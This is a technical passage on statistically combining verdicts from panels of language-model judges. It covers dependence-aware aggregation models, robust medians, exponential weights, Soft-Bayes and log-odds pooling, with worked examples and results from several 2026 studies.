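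If the pair numbers are the same for good and bad answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundancy. If they differ, whether two judges agree is itself evidence about the label. A theorem in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an extreme case in which each judge passes half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, so a single verdict is useless. But the judges tend to vote together on good answers, whether to pass or fail them, and their votes scatter on bad ones. With enough judges, the size of the majority reveals the label almost perfectly, while a model that assumes independence gets no information from the votes. A second theorem shows that a lasting gap between the two methods can remain even if every judge is better than chance.

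The same paper constructs an example with three judges whose error rates are exactly right. For one combination of their votes, the independence assumption gives a label a probability of 96.8%, when the correct probability is 3.8%. That combination occurs on about one item in 400, so the example shows only that such reversals are possible.

The experiments are better evidence of practical value. They used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and estimated every model without labels. The table shows how often each method matched the reference label.

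| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote, independent errors | Ising, same pair numbers for both labels | Ising, separate pair numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Gains of seven or eight percentage points over the independent model are substantial, but they required between 1,000 and 3,000 items. With six judges, the most flexible Ising model has 43 numbers to estimate, compared with 13 for the independent model. With three judges, it has 13, but the verdicts provide only seven numbers from which to estimate them. The model can represent the company's near-copies correctly, but the verdicts alone aren't enough to establish that this explanation is right. By the same count, the most flexible version needs at least five judges.

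### Hidden factors and rating scales

CARE attributes shared errors to hidden factors, such as length or style, that push many judges' scores in the same direction. For ratings, it separates the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores into one part for direct links between a few pairs of judges and another for hidden factors that affect many judges. It treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it.

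A second version is meant for verdicts with two possible labels. It sorts the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between the groups. It then estimates how the judges score good and bad items, with and without a hidden confounder, from the way the groups' scores vary together.

The tests covered 12 benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 small models. The first version had the lowest average error on all six rating tasks. The largest reported reduction in error was 26.8% compared with a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine ratings. Compared with the simple average on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%.

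Of the six classification and preference tasks, the first version was best on two and the second on three. On one of those three, a set of preferences between Reddit replies, the second version was right 69.5% of the time and the first only 54.3%, below the 62.6% from a plain majority vote. An evaluator who picked the first version for that task would have lost 15 percentage points of accuracy and could not have detected the loss without labels.

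CARE can remove some shared errors. When researchers gave judges worthless answers built around the phrase "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted 67% of them and CARE accepted none. For answers built around the word "Solution", CARE only reduced the rate from 56% to 37%. The method also depends on quality being the strongest factor shared across the judges' scores. If length affects the scores more strongly, CARE's estimate of quality will measure length instead. When it is unclear which factor represents quality, CARE's developers suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings, which means that some labels are needed again.

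On a five-point rating scale, Dawid and Skene's model needs 20 numbers per judge. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces this to five by using the order of the ratings, but still assumes that judges' errors are independent. It uses the *graded-response model* from educational testing, in which an item has a hidden quality θ and a judge rates it k or higher with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − βₖ))). The thresholds βₖ measure how strict the judge is, and α measures how sharply it distinguishes good items from bad ones. If a judge gives an average item (θ = 0) a 4 or higher half the time, it gives an item with θ = 1 a 4 or higher 88% of the time when α is 2, but only 55% of the time when α is 0.2. A judge's influence grows roughly with α², so a judge that rates at random has almost no influence.

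Ahn tested 100 random panels of five judges. On 50 news summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.545 for AGORA, 0.518 for both the mean and CARE, and 0.514 for Dawid–Skene. On all 1,600 summaries, AGORA reached 0.568 and Dawid–Skene 0.561. With only 50 summaries, having less to estimate seems to matter more than representing the dependence between judges correctly, although CARE's own tests used much larger panels.

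In panels that included two judges from the same model family, AGORA still beat the mean 96% of the time. This is reassuring if the company only wants to rank answers. But rank correlation does not measure overconfidence, which is the main problem that near-copies cause.

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues also estimate, without labels, how reliably each judge compares pairs of outputs. Their estimates correlate strongly with the judge's consistency, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. But a judge can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example if it always prefers the longer answer.

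The same problem affects every method that uses only the judges' verdicts. Suppose that all the company's judges pass long answers and fail short ones, with a few random slips. Excellent judges would give the same verdicts if long answers were good and short ones bad, so the method can't distinguish the two cases and will rate the company's judges as highly reliable. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits biases that all judges share, and recommends it as a complement to human evaluation in high-stakes settings rather than a replacement.

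### Robust combination without labels

Another approach drops most of the error model and assumes only that a majority of the judges are sound. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the mean of the judges' scores with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This is the ordinary median when judges give a single score, but it differs when they rate several attributes. For example, two sound judges might rate an answer near (2.5, 2.5) on accuracy and clarity while a broken one gives (0, 5). Each of the broken judge's ratings is within the allowed range, but the combination is far from the others, so it has less influence than it would on the mean.

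The geometric median tolerates any failure in fewer than half of the judges, which means one judge in a panel of three. Acharya and colleagues prove that a single broken judge can move the mean by an unlimited amount, but their proof allows scores outside the rating scale. If the company rejects such scores, one broken judge in a panel of three can move the mean by at most 4/3 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

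In one of their tests, they artificially corrupted real judges' scores by replacing 30% of them with random combinations of the lowest and highest ratings. The typical error of a panel of three small models was 1.18 with the geometric median and 1.45 with the mean. The geometric median did better even though, at that corruption rate, two or more of the three judges fail on about 22% of the items, which is beyond what the method is guaranteed to handle. On uncorrupted scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's.

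Natural failures are usually much rarer than 30%. On average, the software could not read the judges' output 0.6% of the time on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, although the rate for the smallest judge reached 33% on the second. The method is therefore good protection against breakdowns, but its theory assumes that sound judges are unbiased. If all three judges add a point for length, their geometric median is also a point too high. If B and C give identical scores, the geometric median equals their score and A has no influence.

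Research on *robust aggregation* in economics and computer science studies how well any rule can do without knowing how the judges' errors are related. In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, Pan, Chen and Kong (2023) study a decision-maker who receives yes-or-no recommendations from two experts. "Regret" has a different meaning in this research. It is the worst-case gap between the rule's probability of being right and that of an ideal aggregator, which sees the experts' private evidence and knows exactly how it relates to the truth. Pan and colleagues credit the approach to Arieli and coauthors.

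Always following the first expert guarantees a regret of at most 0.5, and without further assumptions, no rule can guarantee less. For example, suppose a product will succeed only if two fair coins land differently, and each expert sees one coin. Neither expert learns anything about the outcome, so they always make the same recommendation. Any rule based on it is right half the time, while the ideal aggregator, which sees both coins, is always right.

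If the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, choosing at random when they disagree lowers the regret to 0.25. The lowest regret that a rule can guarantee without randomness is 0.5, or 1/3 if each expert also predicts what the other will recommend.

These figures are much larger than those for online regret because the robust aggregation problem has no track record to learn from, and its comparator has information that the company may never get. A method can therefore have tiny online regret but large regret in the robust aggregation problem.

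### Using error models as experts

The company can combine error models with exponential weights. An error model produces probabilities, so it can be one of the experts, and the log-loss bound holds even if every model in the set is misspecified.

The company could use six experts for the panel with near-copies: the Dawid–Skene posterior, an Ising posterior, a calibrated majority vote and the three recalibrated judges. The calibrated vote uses the majority's past accuracy as its confidence, which is 94% for unanimous verdicts and 54% for split ones. Each recalibrated judge gives 80% confidence to its own verdict. The table shows the experts' expected losses, assuming these calibration figures are already known.

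| Expert | Probability of "good" when B and C pass and A fails | Average log loss | Expected total over 200 labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene, estimated without labels | 99.94% | 1.44 | 288 |
| Ising, if it finds the correct dependence | 52% | 0.37 | 74 |
| Calibrated majority vote | 54% | 0.37 | 75 |
| Judge A, recalibrated | 20% | 0.50 | 100 |
| Judge B, recalibrated | 80% | 0.50 | 100 |
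| Judge C, recalibrated | 80% | 0.50 | 100 |

With equal starting weights, the limit on regret is ln 6, or 1.79. If the Ising model learns the correct dependence, the combined score's expected total is at most about 76. If it learns the same false explanation as Dawid–Skene, every expert is wrong in some way. Even the calibrated vote gives every two-to-one majority a 54% chance of being right, although these majorities are right 80% of the time when A is in the majority and 52% when it isn't. The limit on the expected total is still about 77, because the calibrated vote's probabilities are close enough to the true ones.

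The weights would quickly move away from Dawid–Skene because it gives the correct label a probability of 0.06% or less on about 18% of the answers. One such answer is enough to cut its weight relative to the calibrated vote by a factor of several hundred.

A company that has good reason to believe the judges' errors are independent can give the Dawid–Skene expert a starting weight of 50% and the others 10% each. This limits its regret to 0.69 against Dawid–Skene and 2.30 against any other expert, so the company doesn't lose much if its belief is false. A company that is unsure which version of a method to use can include both. Adding both versions of CARE, for example, would raise the number of experts to eight and the regret limit under equal weights to only 2.08.

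The company can re-estimate the Dawid–Skene and Ising models every night on all the verdicts collected so far, because these models use no labels. The calibrated experts must use only labels that arrived before the answer they are predicting. Otherwise their recorded losses would be too low, and the bound would compare the combined score with predictions that nobody could have made at the time. An expert's total loss includes its losses while it is still learning its calibration. Error models with many judges often produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so the probabilities must be clipped.

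This scheme comes from the theorem rather than from an experiment on language-model judges. The theorem guarantees the limit on regret, but only a trial on a real panel can show whether error models improve on a simple calibrated vote. A related proposal, made for the Ising method, is to use a small labelled set to decide how much dependence to model. Exponential weights would use the same labels without committing to one level of dependence.

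Labels also make it possible to detect the bias that can't be detected from verdicts alone. If every judge passes long, bad answers, human raters will fail some of those answers and all six experts will have large losses. Shifting weight among experts that ignore length can't correct the problem, so the company would have to add an expert that uses length, such as a logistic regression on the judges' verdicts and the answer's word count.

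## Is doing as well as the best judge good enough?

Exponential weights can satisfy its regret bound and still do worse than a plain average of the same judges. The bound compares the method with the best single judge, and a combination of judges can be much better than any one of them.

### Two judges whose errors cancel

Suppose judges A and B rate chatbot answers from 0 to 1. Both are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average), and their errors are independent. A has a mean squared error of 0.04, and B has one of 0.05. Because independent errors partly cancel, the plain average of the two ratings has a mean squared error of only (0.04 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.0225.

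Exponential weights starts at this plain average because each judge begins with half the weight. But B loses 0.01 more than A per answer, so at a learning rate of 1/2, the ratio of B's weight to A's shrinks by 0.5% with every label. The table shows the result if the losses stay close to their averages.

| Labels so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mean squared error of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
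| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.0225 |
| 45 | 56% | 44% | 0.0222 |
| 200 | 73% | 27% | 0.0250 |
| 500 | 92% | 8% | 0.0345 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0395 |

The weights reach the best possible blend after about 45 labels, but they keep moving toward A because B's total loss grows faster. After 1,000 labels, the combined score is hardly better than A alone. Over the 1,000 answers, the method's total squared loss is about 32.5 and A's is 40, so the regret is negative and the guarantee holds easily. The plain average's loss would have been only 22.5.

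You can't tell from B's loss alone whether B is useful. If B's ratings were A's ratings plus random noise, B could have the same mean squared error of 0.05 and would add nothing to A. Exponential weights would give B the same weight in both cases.

Adding the plain average as a third expert fixes this problem. The combined score still starts at the plain average, and the limit on regret becomes 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, so the expected total loss is at most 24.7. In this example the loss would be about 22.4, and the plain average would end with more than 99.9% of the weight.

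Whether the average should get that weight depends on the correlation ρ between the two judges' errors. The average's mean squared error is 0.0225 + 0.0224ρ, which is lower than A's only if ρ is below 0.78. The company doesn't have to know the correlation in advance. If ρ is higher than 0.78, the weight would go to A, and the company's total loss would exceed A's by at most 2.2.

### A bias that both judges share

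Now suppose that both judges rate every answer 0.1 too high. The weights sum to one, so every weighted average of the two ratings is also 0.1 too high. The bias adds 0.1², or 0.01, to every mean squared error. A's rises to 0.05, B's to 0.06 and the plain average's to 0.0325. With a hundred such judges, the independent errors would almost vanish from the average, but the 0.01 would remain. The regret bound still holds, because the best judge has the same bias as the combined score.

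If B's bias were −0.1 instead, the plain average would have no bias. Weighting can exploit differences between judges, but it can't correct a mistake they all make.

To remove the shared bias, the company needs an expert that can predict something other than a weighted average of the ratings. One option is the plain average minus the mean of its past errors. After 100 labels, the uncertainty in that mean adds only about 0.0002 to the mean squared error, which would be 0.0227 for the corrected average. This correction works only if the bias is constant.

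### How much error real judges share

In May 2026, Kohli measured shared error among nine judges from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two explanations of a short story. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items. The reference label for each item was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators, which makes these labels unusually reliable.

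The study converts error correlations into a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. On MNLI, r was 0.39, so nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

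The table shows the accuracy of several ways to combine the nine verdicts. RewardBench, a fourth test, asks which of two responses is better.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weights by accuracy | Weights by error correlation | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 88.7% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% |

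Weighting the judges by accuracy gained almost nothing because the weights were nearly equal. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so the strongest judge had only 1.1 times the weight of the weakest. With weights that close, any five judges outvote the other four, so the weights could change the outcome only when the vote was tied, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items. Weights based on correlations between the judges' errors differ more, but they are hard to estimate, and on AlphaNLI they did worse than a plain majority.

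Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have gained 6.5 percentage points, so Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the shared errors is too strong. Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces the judges' errors, and a panel with few effective votes may still contain one very good judge.

These results favour a method that concentrates its weight, but this is an inference from the regret bound, since nobody ran exponential weights on this panel. On AlphaNLI the best judge made 88 errors. If the company treats each verdict as a prediction of 0 or 1 and uses squared loss, exponential weights over the nine judges would have a total loss of at most 88 + 2 ln 9, or 92.4. The majority verdict was wrong 113 times. On RewardBench the figures are 49.4 and 73. The combined score would be a fraction rather than a verdict, so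 the company couldn't read its accuracy directly from these totals.

The best judge has an advantage in the table because the study identified it with the same labels that measured its accuracy, a choice no evaluator could have made beforehand. The regret bound accounts for this, since it also compares against the best judge in hindsight and adds 4.4 to that judge's loss to allow for not knowing which judge is best. On MNLI, the best judge and the majority were about equally accurate, so concentrating the weight on the best judge would have gained nothing.

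### Stronger judges share more of their errors

The judges in that study were old by late 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table gives results for four panels on 400 RewardBench pairs and on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety.

| Panel | Average judge, RewardBench | Effective judges, RewardBench | Majority vote, RewardBench | Majority vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
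|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight judges | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different developers, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, compared with 0.20 for the small judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, so a majority vote among them improved little on the best one. On the safety pairs, the three were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority verdict was less accurate than that.

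Adding the five small judges to the six larger ones improved the majority vote on both datasets. But on RewardBench, the panel of three was still the most accurate, even though it had the fewest effective judges. Choosing the panel with the largest number of effective judges would therefore have worked well on one dataset and badly on the other.

The number of effective judges can rise even as a panel's verdicts get worse. Hossain and colleagues altered reference labels to simulate a group of judges with the same weakness failing together. With 20% of the labels altered, the panel appeared to have 6.0 effective judges instead of 3.4, while its majority verdicts became less reliable. Low correlation is therefore not enough reason to trust a vote. Entering the majority vote of each candidate panel as an expert and comparing their losses on human labels is safer. With the four panels in the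 table, regret under squared loss would be at most 2 ln 4, or about 2.8.

### When weaker judges are worth keeping

A weak judge can improve a probability estimate even if it never changes a verdict. Suppose that half the answers are good, judge A is right 80% of the time and judge B 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, A is more likely to be right, so the best verdict is always A's. But A is right 90% of the time when B agrees and only 63% of the time when B disagrees. Reporting these probabilities gives an average log loss of 0.447, compared with 0.500 for always giving A's verdict a probability of 80%.

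*Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves a general version of this point. If the evaluator knows how the judges' verdicts relate to the true label, adding a judge can never raise the lowest achievable expected log loss, because the evaluator can ignore the new judge. The paper states the result for independent judges, but the proof doesn't use independence. The result is consistent with the nine-judge study, because a weak judge can still hurt a plain majority vote, which gives it a full vote.

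In practice, the evaluator must estimate the ideal combination from labels, and the paper's experiments test whether this is worthwhile. They compare a full panel with its five most accurate judges on four benchmarks, using the same calibration method for both. On JudgeBench, before calibration, the five best judges were right 79% of the time and the full panel of 38 was right 74% of the time. After calibration, the full panel had the lower log loss on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, with 174 judges, the loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five.

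Those tiny losses are weak evidence. On JudgeBench, calibration also raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. This calibration keeps the answers in nearly the same order and mainly moves the cutoff between the two verdicts, which should not turn a mediocre vote into a perfect one. Most likely, almost all the correct answers had the same label, so calibration could reach a loss near zero by predicting that label every time. A simpler correction that can't move the cutoff left the log loss at 0.545. The theorem is a better reason than the experiments to keep weak judges.

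JudgeMoE, the network that weights six small judges separately for each item, is a more convincing test. The correlation between its judges' errors averaged 0.78, so there was little room for any combination to help. Liu and colleagues fixed the design after ten test conditions and then added six more. Across all sixteen, JudgeMoE's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.039 higher than the best single judge's, and it was ahead in twelve. This is firmer evidence than the original ten conditions, although several conditions share a dataset.

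The benefit of item-specific weights is less certain. JudgeMoE's lead over fixed weights that accounted for the judges' error correlations was 0.025, and it was ahead in only nine of the sixteen conditions. A learned combination can also do worse than one of its judges alone. COMET, a specialised translation metric, had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on its own. When Liu and colleagues added it to a panel of language models and retrained the network, the combination reached only 0.16.

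An online method reduces the harm from that failure if it treats COMET and the learned combination as separate experts, with each one's scores converted to the human rating scale. The company's squared loss would then stay close to that of the better expert, although the bound does not apply to rank correlation.

The company can also use item-specific weights online by grouping answers by the topic of the question, such as billing or technical support, and keeping separate weights for each group. Regret is then measured against the best judge for each group, which may differ between groups. The regret limits add up, so with three judges, four groups and log loss, the total limit is 4 ln 3, or about 4.4.

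### Competing with the best fixed blend

To compete with blends other than the plain average, the company can enter eleven blends of A and B as experts, with A's share set to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The table compares this option with others for the unbiased pair of judges from the beginning, over 1,000 answers with squared loss. The last column is the comparator's expected loss plus the regret limit.

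| Method | Comparator | Comparator's expected loss | Limit on regret | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights over A and B | Judge A | 40.0 | 1.4 | 41.4 |
| The same with the plain average added | Plain average | 22.5 | 2.2 | 24.7 |
| Exponential weights over eleven blends | 60% A, 40% B | 22.4 | 4.8 | 27.2 |
| Gradient-based weights | Best blend, 56% A | 22.2 | 37.2 | 59.4 |

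Gradient-based weights use the same exponential rule but replace each judge's own loss with the rate at which the combined score's loss would change if that judge had slightly more weight. For squared loss, this rate is 2 × (combined score − label) × the judge's rating. If the combined score was too high, judges with high ratings lose weight relative to those with low ratings, even if the low ratings were further from the label.

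This solves the problem in the first example. A and B have the same expected gradient when A has 56% of the weight, so on average the weights settle at the best blend instead of drifting past it.

This method has a weaker guarantee because the gradients lack the curvature of squared loss, so the limit on regret grows with the square root of the number of answers. In this example the method would probably lose about 22.5, because it starts near the best blend, but the theorem guarantees only that the loss will be at most 59.4, which is worse than the guarantee for plain exponential weights. A more ambitious comparator is useful only if it gains more than the additional regret.

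With log loss, gradient-based weights have a more serious problem. The gradient for each judge depends on the probability that judge gave the correct label, divided by the probability the combined score gave it. If the combined score gave the label 0.1% and a judge with almost no weight gave it 90%, the ratio is 900, and that judge may receive nearly all the weight. *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) constructs sequences on which the weights swing back and forth like this and the regret becomes very large. A learning rate low enough to prevent these swings leaves the method barely able to learn.

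Their alternative multiplies each judge's weight by 1 − η + η × (the judge's probability for the correct label / the combined score's probability for it). At η = 1, this is exponential weights with a learning rate of 1. With smaller values, the weights change more slowly, and a judge loses at most a fraction η of its weight on one answer, even if it gave the correct label a probability of zero.

In the first example of the online method, a single label moved the weights of three equally weighted judges to 8%, 31% and 62%. Soft-Bayes with η = 0.1 would move them only to 31%, 33% and 36%. A judge gains the most weight when it is right about an answer that the current blend gets wrong, so a judge that is mediocre overall can keep its weight by being right where the others are wrong.

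With N judges and T answers, the regret of Soft-Bayes against the best fixed blend is at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N, for any judge reports and labels. For three judges and 1,000 answers, that is 116, or 0.12 per answer. In the earlier run of 200 answers, a fixed blend lost 90 and the best judge lost 98, a difference of 8, while the bound would be 52. The bound is too loose to justify the method at that scale, though the actual regret may be much lower.

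For a small panel, a grid of blends gives a much better guarantee. With three judges and weights in steps of 10%, there are 66 blends, and the regret against the best of them under log loss is at most ln 66, or 4.2. If the blend that lost 90 is on the grid, the total loss is at most 94.2, compared with the 99.1 that exponential weights lost when run over the three judges alone.

The drawback is computation, since nine judges have 43,758 such blends and twenty have about 20 million. Orseau and colleagues note that other methods also achieve regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, but none of them runs in time proportional to the number of judges, whereas Soft-Bayes does.

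### Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities

A *logarithmic pool* averages the judges' log-odds, using weights that sum to one, and converts the result back to a probability. If one judge gives an answer a 0.1% chance of passing and another gives it 50%, the equal-weight pool is about 3%, while the average of the probabilities is about 25%. Confident judges influence the pool more than they influence the average of the probabilities, which is sensible only if their confidence is justified.

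Neyman and Roughgarden show in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that an evaluator who sets the pool's weights before seeing the judges' probabilities can't guarantee small regret on every sequence. Suppose the evaluator gives judge A at least half the weight. On the first answer, A gives the correct label a probability of exp(−T), where T is the number of answers to come, and B gives it 50%. The pool's log loss is then at least about T/2. If B gives every later correct label a probability of 1, B's total loss is 0.69, and the evaluator can't make up the difference on later answers.

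They avoid this by assuming that every judge is calibrated. Then their method's expected regret against the best pool grows as √T × log T. The judges' errors may be correlated in any way, which is a major advantage for panels of language models. But each judge has to be calibrated on every answer, conditional on what has happened so far. A judge that is overconfident in January and underconfident in February doesn't qualify, even if the two errors cancel over the year.

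We only need to assume that no judge understates a label's probability by more than some constant factor, which is weaker than assuming exact calibration. Clipping guarantees this bound, since a probability of at least 1% can be too low by at most a factor of 100.

Clipping the probabilities also limits the log loss, so ordinary gradient-based weighting works without any assumption about calibration, but the constant in the regret bound is large. With three judges, 1,000 answers and probabilities clipped to between 1% and 99%, the standard bound on regret is about 215. For comparison, always predicting 50% would give a total log loss of 693.

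The impossibility result applies only if the combined score must itself be a logarithmic pool. The company can avoid it by entering 66 logarithmic pools with fixed weights as experts and averaging their probabilities with exponential weights. Its regret against the best of the 66 is then at most 4.2 on any sequence, even if no judge is calibrated. This follows from the proof of the log-loss bound.

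Neither kind of averaging can produce a probability higher than the most confident judge's. If judges A and B, with accuracies of 80% and 70%, give their verdicts those probabilities, no blend or pool can exceed 80% when they agree, although the correct probability is 90%. The best blend has an average log loss of 0.484 and the best pool 0.485, only slightly better than A's 0.500. Adding the two log-odds instead of averaging them gives exactly the right probabilities and a loss of 0.447.

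Logistic regression can learn to do this because its weights don't have to sum to one. The method that competes with every logistic regression at once is therefore worth considering for judges with partly independent errors. JudgeMoE makes a similar but more limited adjustment. It averages the judges' log probabilities and divides the result by 0.7, which makes the combined prediction more confident.

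### Competing with the best voting committee

Liu and Etesami use a different comparator, the committee of experts whose majority vote is most accurate. Their search relies on a lemma that the best committee always consists of the K most accurate experts, for some K, so it has to consider only one committee of each size. The lemma makes sense when errors are independent, because replacing a member with a more accurate expert can then only improve the vote.

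They add that their guarantees still hold for correlated experts, since the method needs only each expert's individual accuracy. But the lemma itself does not hold when experts are correlated. Suppose that three judges are near-copies with accuracies of 80%, 79% and 78%, and each is wrong on every answer that a better copy gets wrong. Two other judges have accuracies of 70% and 69%, and their errors are independent of each other and of the copies' errors.

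| Committee | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| Best judge alone | 80.0% |
| Two most accurate | 79.5% |
| Three most accurate | 79.0% |
| Four most accurate | 79.2% |
| All five | 79.4% |
| The 80%, 70% and 69% judges | 82.2% |

The table assumes that ties are broken at random. The best committee leaves out the second and third most accurate judges because they repeat the first judge's mistakes. A method that uses only individual accuracies can't identify this committee. If the method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, it predicts that all five judges together will be right 90.0% of the time and chooses them, although they are slightly less accurate than the best judge alone.

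Exponential weights can compete with the best committee without such an assumption. Five judges form 31 possible committees, and a single human label is enough to score them all. If each committee's majority verdict is treated as an expert, the limit on regret under squared loss is 2 ln 31, or about 6.9. Over 1,000 answers, the best committee in the table would make about 178 errors and the best judge about 200, so the additional regret is small compared with the roughly 22 errors avoided.

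Nine judges can form 511 committees, and the limit is 12.5, which is still manageable. For twenty judges the limit is only 27.7, but the company would have to track more than a million committees. It could instead include only the few it has reason to consider, such as a committee with one judge from each developer.

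## What do the weights measure?

In the company's run of 200 checked answers, judge C ended with 99.8% of the weight. That weight does not imply that C is nearly always right, that C is almost certainly the best judge, or that the company could switch off A and B.

### A comparison of total losses

If the judges start with equal weights, each judge's weight is proportional to exp(−η × its total loss). Dividing one weight by another removes the rescaling, which leaves

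ln(weight of C / weight of B) = η × (total loss of B − total loss of C).

At a learning rate of 1, with total log losses of 104 for B and 98 for C, the right-hand side is 6, so C has e⁶ (about 403) times as much weight as B. If the starting weights differ, the log of their ratio is the only other term on the right-hand side.

The weights therefore compare the judges' log losses on these 200 answers, measured against these raters' labels. The exponential turns a small difference in loss into a large difference in weight. C's loss is only 0.03 per answer lower than B's. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct label was 61.3% for C and 59.5% for B.

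The weights depend on the learning rate as much as on the losses, so readers can infer little from a weight without knowing the rate. At a rate of 0.1, the same 200 answers would give C only 1.8 times B's weight. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, makes the general point that multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which parameter is best, but does change how concentrated the weights are.

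Under log loss and a learning rate of 1, the ratio of two weights is a *Bayes factor*. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* (Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues, 2017) describes the Bayes factor as a comparison of how well two models predict. The ratio gives the odds that C rather than B is the true source of the labels only if one of them is. The Bayesian interpretation of the weights relies on this assumption, which is implausible.

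Jewson reviews another justification for the same weights, developed by Bissiri and coauthors, which doesn't need a true source. Applied to a panel, it says that exponential weights minimise the sum of two terms:

1. the weighted average of the judges' total losses
2. 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

With three judges, equal starting weights and a learning rate of 1, the second term can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10, even if one judge gets all the weight. The first term has no such limit, because the gap between a better and a worse judge grows with the number of answers. The weight therefore ends up on one judge unless the judges' totals stay very close.

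The first term also averages the judges' separate losses instead of measuring the loss of their combined score. A judge therefore gains no weight for errors that cancel another judge's, which is why the weights moved past the best blend in the earlier example of two unbiased judges.

### Weights and accuracy

Suppose judge A is right 80% of the time and judge B 70% of the time, and each assigns that probability to its own verdicts. Their expected log losses are 0.500 and 0.611 per answer. After 100 answers, the expected difference between their total losses is 11.0, which gives A about 60,000 times B's weight. After 200 answers, the ratio is about four billion to one, although neither judge's accuracy has changed.

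These are averages, and actual runs vary widely. If the judges' errors are independent, the difference after 100 answers has a standard deviation of 6.8. Ratios of 70 to one and 50 million to one would both be unremarkable, and B would be ahead in about one run in twenty.

The log-odds weights for a vote of independent judges, which *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits to Nitzan and Paroush, are by contrast 1.39 for A and 0.85 for B, a ratio of 1.6 to one, however many answers the judges have graded. A log-odds weight measures how far one verdict should move our belief about one answer, while exponential weights compare two judges' entire records. Exponential weights therefore become more extreme as labels accumulate, whereas additional labels only make the estimates of the log-odds weights more precise.

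Exponential weights also depend on confidence. Suppose two judges always return the same verdicts and are right on 16 of the first 20 answers, but one gives its verdicts a probability of 80% and the other 99%. The first judge then has about 5,300 times the second's weight. This helps the combined score, because the second judge is overconfident, but it isn't evidence that the second judge is worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

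The choice of loss can even reverse the order of the judges. In this example, A is more accurate but overconfident.

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Expected log loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 99% | 0.929 | 0.196 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 |

Under log loss, B soon has nearly all the weight. Under squared loss with a learning rate of 1/2, A has about 1,000 times B's weight after 1,000 typical answers. Both sets of weights are correct for their own loss. Log loss has no upper limit, so it penalises A's confident mistakes much more heavily.

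A weight also differs from a reliability parameter in an error model such as Ahn's, because that parameter is estimated from the judges' ratings alone, without human labels.

### Poor judges and duplicates

Weights are relative, so one judge can have nearly all the weight even when every judge on the panel is poor. Suppose three judges have total log losses of 150, 160 and 170 over 200 answers. The best judge has 99.995% of the weight, but its loss is higher than the 139 it would have had by always answering 50%.

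Adding a simple baseline as a fourth expert shows this. An expert that always answers 50% would end with about 87,000 times the best judge's weight. A more demanding baseline always predicts the usual pass rate. If the company knows that about 80% of its answers pass, that baseline would total about 100 over 200 answers. Judge C's 98 is barely better, and adding the baseline would reduce C's share of the weight from 99.8% to 89%.

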